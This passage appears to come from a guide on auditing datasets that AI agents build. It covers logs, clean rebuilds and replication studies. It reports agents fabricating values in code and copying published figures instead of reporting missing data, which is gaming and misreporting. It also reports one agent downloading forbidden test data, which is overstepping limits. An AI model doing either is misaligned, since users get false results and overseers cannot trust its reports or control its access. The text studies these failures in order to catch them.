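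Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the saved record and an auditing agent to search it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the record from the effect of the agent.

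The record also helped with an error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent downloaded the test data for a protein-prediction task despite instructions not to. An auditing agent traced some suspicious predictions to that download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the version from before the download, blocked the address and reran the later rounds. The downloaded numbers were real, so checking their accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

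### Traced values can be wrong, and untraced values can be right

If the log is complete and a value matches an entry, the auditor knows that the source sent that number under that label at that time. The source may still have sent only part of the data, so the log also needs an expected row count. The agent may also have made a poor request or misused the data, such as by averaging five national rates without weighting them by labour force.

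In Gurram's experiment with wrong inputs, the harness changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, for example by switching the city in a weather request from London to Manchester. In the 376 comparisons where the altered run had no input errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call correctly. An answer giving Manchester's temperature would match the log, so an auditor also has to compare the logged request with what the user asked for.

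A missing match does not prove that a value is false either. In the test papers of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, annotators traced 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker had left uncertified. Often the right entry was there, but other numbers in the sentence had lowered its score or another entry had scored higher. Maxwell's program also checks whether receipts support an agent's claims to have completed an action. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

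If the log covers all of the agent's internet traffic and contains no request to the office, the agent fabricated all fifty values in the economist's file, even if every one is correct. If the agent's scripts could reach the internet without leaving an entry, a missing request doesn't show that the agent fabricated the values, and the economist would have to download the rates again to check them.

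## Rebuilding the dataset from the raw source

Rerunning the agent's script would give the economist the same fifty rates and the same chart, because the numbers are in the script. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that a faithful rerun of an analysis also reproduces its bugs. A rebuild is a better test because it starts from the office's data and uses none of the agent's code or saved files.

A rerun is more informative if she first deletes the saved files and disconnects the computer from the internet. If the script still produces all fifty rates, it must contain them. If it stops with an error, it depends on a saved file or a download, but it might still download the office's file without using it.

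### Searching the code for made-up values

Anyone who opened the economist's short script would see the table at once. In a longer program, it is worth searching for:

- tables, lists or long strings of numbers
- random-number generators, which some agents have used to replace failed downloads
- fallback code that supplies a value when a request fails
- data files that the program reads but did not download

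Many numbers in a script are harmless. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, narrows them down by extracting every number and piece of text from an agent's code and keeping those that also appear in the expected answers. A person then judges each match. For a dataset, the checker could list the numbers that appear in both the script and the finished file. A 2019 is probably a year and a 100 probably converts a fraction to a percentage, but the script should not contain fifty unemployment rates.

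This search misses values that the code generates. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three small models to write programs for 992 mathematics problems and told them not to insert known answers. Of the 7,593 programs, 38.4% did not compute the answer they returned. Only 92 of 1,843 answers written directly into the code matched the published ones, so the models had made most of them up rather than recalled them.

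GPT-5.4 mini also wrote a formula that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result. It used the formula for 792 problems and got none of them right. The code contained no typed-in answers, so a search for them would have found nothing. The models had to submit their first attempt without testing it, and stronger agents may rarely write such formulas. But an agent could fill a dataset in a similar way, for example by starting each country at 8% and adding a small wave from year to year.

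A more thorough check is to trace each column from the finished file back to where its values enter the program. If the values come from a line of code rather than a downloaded file, the agent supplied them itself.

### The rebuild, step by step

1. Copy the agent's file and any saved raw replies to a place that the new code can't read. Delete everything else the run left behind, including cached downloads and half-processed tables.
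2. Set up a clean environment, such as a new virtual machine, and record the software versions.
3. Download the data again from the named source. Record the request, the time, the data version and a hash of the reply.
4. Write new code from a description of the dataset, without looking at the agent's script.
5. Change one value in a copy of the download and run the new code on it. The matching cell should change, along with any totals that depend on it.
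6. Match the two files by country, year and series, and list every difference, including cells that appear in only one file.

Deleting saved files matters because many programs look for a saved copy before they download anything. If the agent saved its typed-in table as a cached download, the "new" dataset could contain the old numbers. Writing new code keeps the checker from copying the agent's mistakes. If the agent's script selects youth unemployment by accident, a checker who adapts that script will probably select it too.

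If the new download has the same hash as a raw reply the harness saved during the original run, the source has not changed, so any difference between the datasets must come from the processing. A different hash is harder to interpret because some files include the download time and so change even when the data do not.

The aim is to make the code repeatable, because the agent's own output can vary from run to run. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend saving the code, software environment and data versions so that someone else can rerun the analysis and get the same results within a stated tolerance.

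### Sorting the differences

Suppose the economist had also asked for the number of unemployed people. This table, made up for illustration, compares six cells from the agent's file with the same cells rebuilt from the raw source.

| Cell | Agent's file | Rebuilt file | What the checker finds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, rate, 2018 | 15.3 | 15.26 | 15.26 rounds to 15.3 | Rounding |
| Italy, rate, 2024 | 6.5 | 6.6 | The office published 6.5 until last week, after the agent's run | Revision |
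| France, unemployed people, 2019 | 2,480 | 2,480,000 | The whole column is 1,000 times too small | Unit error |
| Portugal, rate, 2020 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 22.5 is the youth rate, and the other years match that series too | Wrong item |
| Greece, rate, 2017 | 21.9 | 21.5 | No match in any related series or earlier release | No source |
| Greece, rate, 2021 | 14.8 | Blank | The office has never published a figure | No source |

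A later revision can explain an old figure only if that figure was current when the agent ran. If Italy's 6.5 had matched a release that the office replaced two years before the run, the agent could not have downloaded it from the current table.

The "wrong item" label also requires more than one matching cell, since a single match in a large database may be a coincidence. A whole row that matches the youth series is much better evidence.

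A value is classed as "no source" when the other explanations for it fail. The agent may have interpolated the value or taken it from a page that no longer exists, but it is sensible to treat it as fabricated until someone finds such an explanation.

Language models seem better at finding differences than at explaining them. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents recomputed the results of published social-science papers, and GPT-5.4 traced the discrepancies to their sources. People who checked 53 of these discrepancies agreed that 49 were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated source of the error in only 33 of the 49 and were unsure about another 10. Of 334 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6% to it. A person should therefore review the causes a model gives, especially before concluding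 that an agent made something up.

A matching cell does not show how the agent got its value. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that extract values from datasheets. In 25 of its test runs, the agent had no tools for navigating the document, but the researchers set its final answer to an accepted value. A check of the answer alone would pass all 25. Comparing the agent's file with a rebuilt one has the same limit, but this matters less because the economist can use the rebuilt file, whose origin she knows.

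### Choosing a tolerance

For values the agent should have copied, the tolerance only needs to cover rounding, so the checker can use the same half-unit limit as in a log search. A value rounded to 15.3 matches 15.26 but not 15.2. If both files use the same number of decimals, the values should be identical.

Percentage tolerances are often too generous for this purpose. Kohler and colleagues gave a recomputed value their top grade if it was within 2% of the published one. That tolerance is reasonable for statistical results that depend on many small choices. But for an unemployment rate of 14.1%, it would accept anything from about 13.8% to 14.4%, and a strong model filling the table from memory might pass in most cells.

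Relative errors can also be misleadingly large when the published value is near zero. If GDP growth was 0.1% and the file has 0.2%, the relative error is 100%, although the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. Kohler and colleagues switched to absolute differences when the published value was smaller than 0.001. For growth rates, using percentage points throughout is simpler.

Unit errors need separate treatment. Kohler and colleagues informally checked the largest discrepancies and found that most came from units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. Others arose because the agent chose the wrong dataset from several similar ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Kohler and colleagues describe a comparison program that could rescale values when they differed by roughly a power of ten. Rescaling helps find the cause, but a checker should still report the error, because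 someone who uses the agent's file will get the wrong units.

### When the source has changed or is out of reach

A rebuild downloads today's figures, so revisions can make a file that the agent downloaded correctly look wrong. The best protection is a raw reply that the harness saved during the original run. Without one, the checker needs an archived version of the data from the same date, which not every statistics office provides. Kuznetsov and colleagues want data providers to give every version a permanent identifier and a hash, and always to define "latest". A checker could then request the exact version that the agent should have used.

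Some sources can't be downloaded automatically. Kuznetsov and colleagues mention datasets whose licences a person has to accept on a website before an agent can continue. If a source has disappeared, the checker can rebuild the dataset only from a saved copy. This tests the processing but not the download, and the copy is good evidence only if the harness saved it. When part of a source is unavailable, the rebuild should leave those cells blank and report them, because filling them from a similar source would repeat the fault the rebuild is supposed to detect.

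Rate limits make large rebuilds slow. If a server allows 100 requests an hour and each cell needs its own request, 50,000 cells would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. The random sample of 59 cells described earlier would take about 35 minutes.

Sampling saves less work when each cell summarises a lot of raw data. A regional average temperature may depend on thousands of grid points, and the checker has to retrieve all of them to recalculate it. CMIP6, a major archive of climate-model output, holds an estimated twenty petabytes, so downloading everything is not practical. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend selecting and processing data on the archive's own servers. The checker then relies on the servers' software being correct and should compare at least a few results with calculations from the raw files.

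### Recomputing published results without the original code

Replication studies offer some evidence of how well agents could rebuild a dataset themselves. Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication had already reproduced. Each agent received the original data, a description of the methods and empty copies of the results tables, but not the paper, its results or its code. The agent had to write a new program for each table.

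Hiding the published results mattered because agents that could see them in early versions of the experiment often copied them. For the final version, the researchers searched the traces for forbidden files and web addresses. They also had GPT-5.4-mini check the agents' programs for typed-in results. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean, although the second group may include runs with too little code to judge. Those 42 runs scored lower on average, so typing in results evidently did not explain the agents' success.

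The tables contained 5,149 regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another. Across seven combinations of model and harness, the agents got the sign right for 75–91% of the coefficients they produced. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest score, in different harnesses. In the harness where it scored highest, more than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the margin for a 95% confidence interval, and more than 40% were almost exact. These figures exclude the coefficients that agents failed to produce, on average about a fifth of the total.

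GPT-5.4 judged incomplete descriptions in the papers to be the most common source of discrepancies. One paper left out how its data coded political parties. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. The economist's description of her dataset therefore has to be specific. "Unemployment rate" could mean several series, so two competent people could rebuild different files from it.

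Kohler and colleagues also tested whether the agents had remembered the results. They compared the agents' scores on five papers published before August 2025, which they give as the models' training cutoff, with scores on five published afterwards. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 did significantly worse on the later papers, and scores on those papers were slightly higher. This is mildly reassuring, but with five papers in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate effect of memory.

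Individual coefficients varied more between repeated runs than the overall scores did. The researchers ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade, but in 25–32% of the coefficient comparisons, the two values differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. If an agent's rebuild disagrees with the first file, the error may be in the rebuild.

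### Rerunning the original code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents an easier job by supplying the original code as well as the data. The 221 tasks came from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task was to run the code and report one coefficient from a table. The researchers first ran the code three times and kept only results that were identical each time. They removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, and blocked web searches.

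Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Code harness, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex, in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 62.1%, partly because it often failed to get old code running. Codex needed extra instructions to reach that score. Alizadeh and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that it scored 47.2% with the prompt they used for Claude Code.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under three conditions.

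| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4 | 100 | 62.1 | 100 |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 90.0 |
| The same, with a request to match the paper | 94.1 | 70.0 | 74.1 | 60.0 |

When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that the data were missing. Their overall scores still rose, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the harm from asking agents to match the published results. Codex did get worse when asked to do this, but Claude Code did no worse than with the paper alone, so access to the paper was apparently enough to cause its copying. With only ten impossible tasks and three runs of each, small differences in these columns mean little.

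Several tests support the view that the agents computed their results rather than recalling them. Claude Code scored 93.3% on papers from before its training cutoff and 96.2% on later ones, and Codex scored about 63% on both. When the researchers asked the agents to identify the papers from the anonymised files, Claude Code correctly gave all four of title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them, and Codex for none. An agent could still remember a result without being able to name the paper. The cutoff dates are also uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues used April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex, while Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for the same two models. If the later date is right, some of the papers treated as new may have been in the training data.

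On 28 social-science papers from another benchmark, CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed these details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The researchers suspect that the agents had used the details to retrieve or infer answers. That is plausible, but the share of tasks on which Codex's code failed outright also rose from 0% to 16.7%, so the editing may have made some of the code harder to run.

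### Why supplied data is an easier test

These results show that agents can often analyse data correctly when it is already in their folder. Neither experiment tested fetching data, which the economist's agent had to do. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents rarely question a partial reply, so a model that analyses a supplied file correctly could still build a dataset from an incomplete download.

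The agents also had less opportunity to use memorised data. Few models will have memorised thousands of survey responses, and the researchers took care to hide the published results. An agent asked to download national unemployment rates, however, may already have memorised them. The closest comparison is the condition in which the agents had the paper but not the data, where both sometimes used published figures in place of the missing data.

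Both sets of papers were also unusually suitable, because Kohler and colleagues started with reproducible papers and excluded any without usable data, and Alizadeh and colleagues chose results they had confirmed in their own reruns. A test of whether agents fetch data faithfully would need a live source, some staged failures and a log for checking whether each value came from that source.

### Whether a second agent can do the rebuild

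An agent can make a rebuild much cheaper. In the earlier version of their paper, Kohler and colleagues report average run times of 8 to 35 minutes and costs of $0.93 to $7.54 per paper. But if the economist asks a second agent for the same fifty rates, it may also type them from memory. The two files would then match, but she would have no more evidence than before.

Using a different company's model helps only partly, because models from different companies can still have memorized the same figure for Spain's unemployment rate. In the earlier version, Kohler and colleagues found that agents tended to agree more than chance would predict, particularly when they came from the same developer. They compared grades for whole papers, though, so some of the agreement may reflect which papers were hard.

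Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that reviewers come from different model families, and that they rerun the code and check the results with tools instead of only voting. They cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent made a group less accurate and more likely to agree on wrong answers.

The safest arrangement is for the second agent only to write code. The harness or the economist downloads the data and hides the first agent's numbers from the second agent. The second agent writes code that reads the download, and the harness runs it without internet access. Running the code again on a copy of the download with one value changed, as in step 5, then shows whether the code uses that value. This test is more conclusive than giving an agent an altered file, because an ordinary script processes the altered file just as it does the real one.

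Two agents can still make the same mistake in the analysis, as five of six models did with the river-flow data, so a person should read the code that selects the series, units and years. With only fifty rates, the economist can skip the second agent, download the office's table herself and compare the two files in a spreadsheet.
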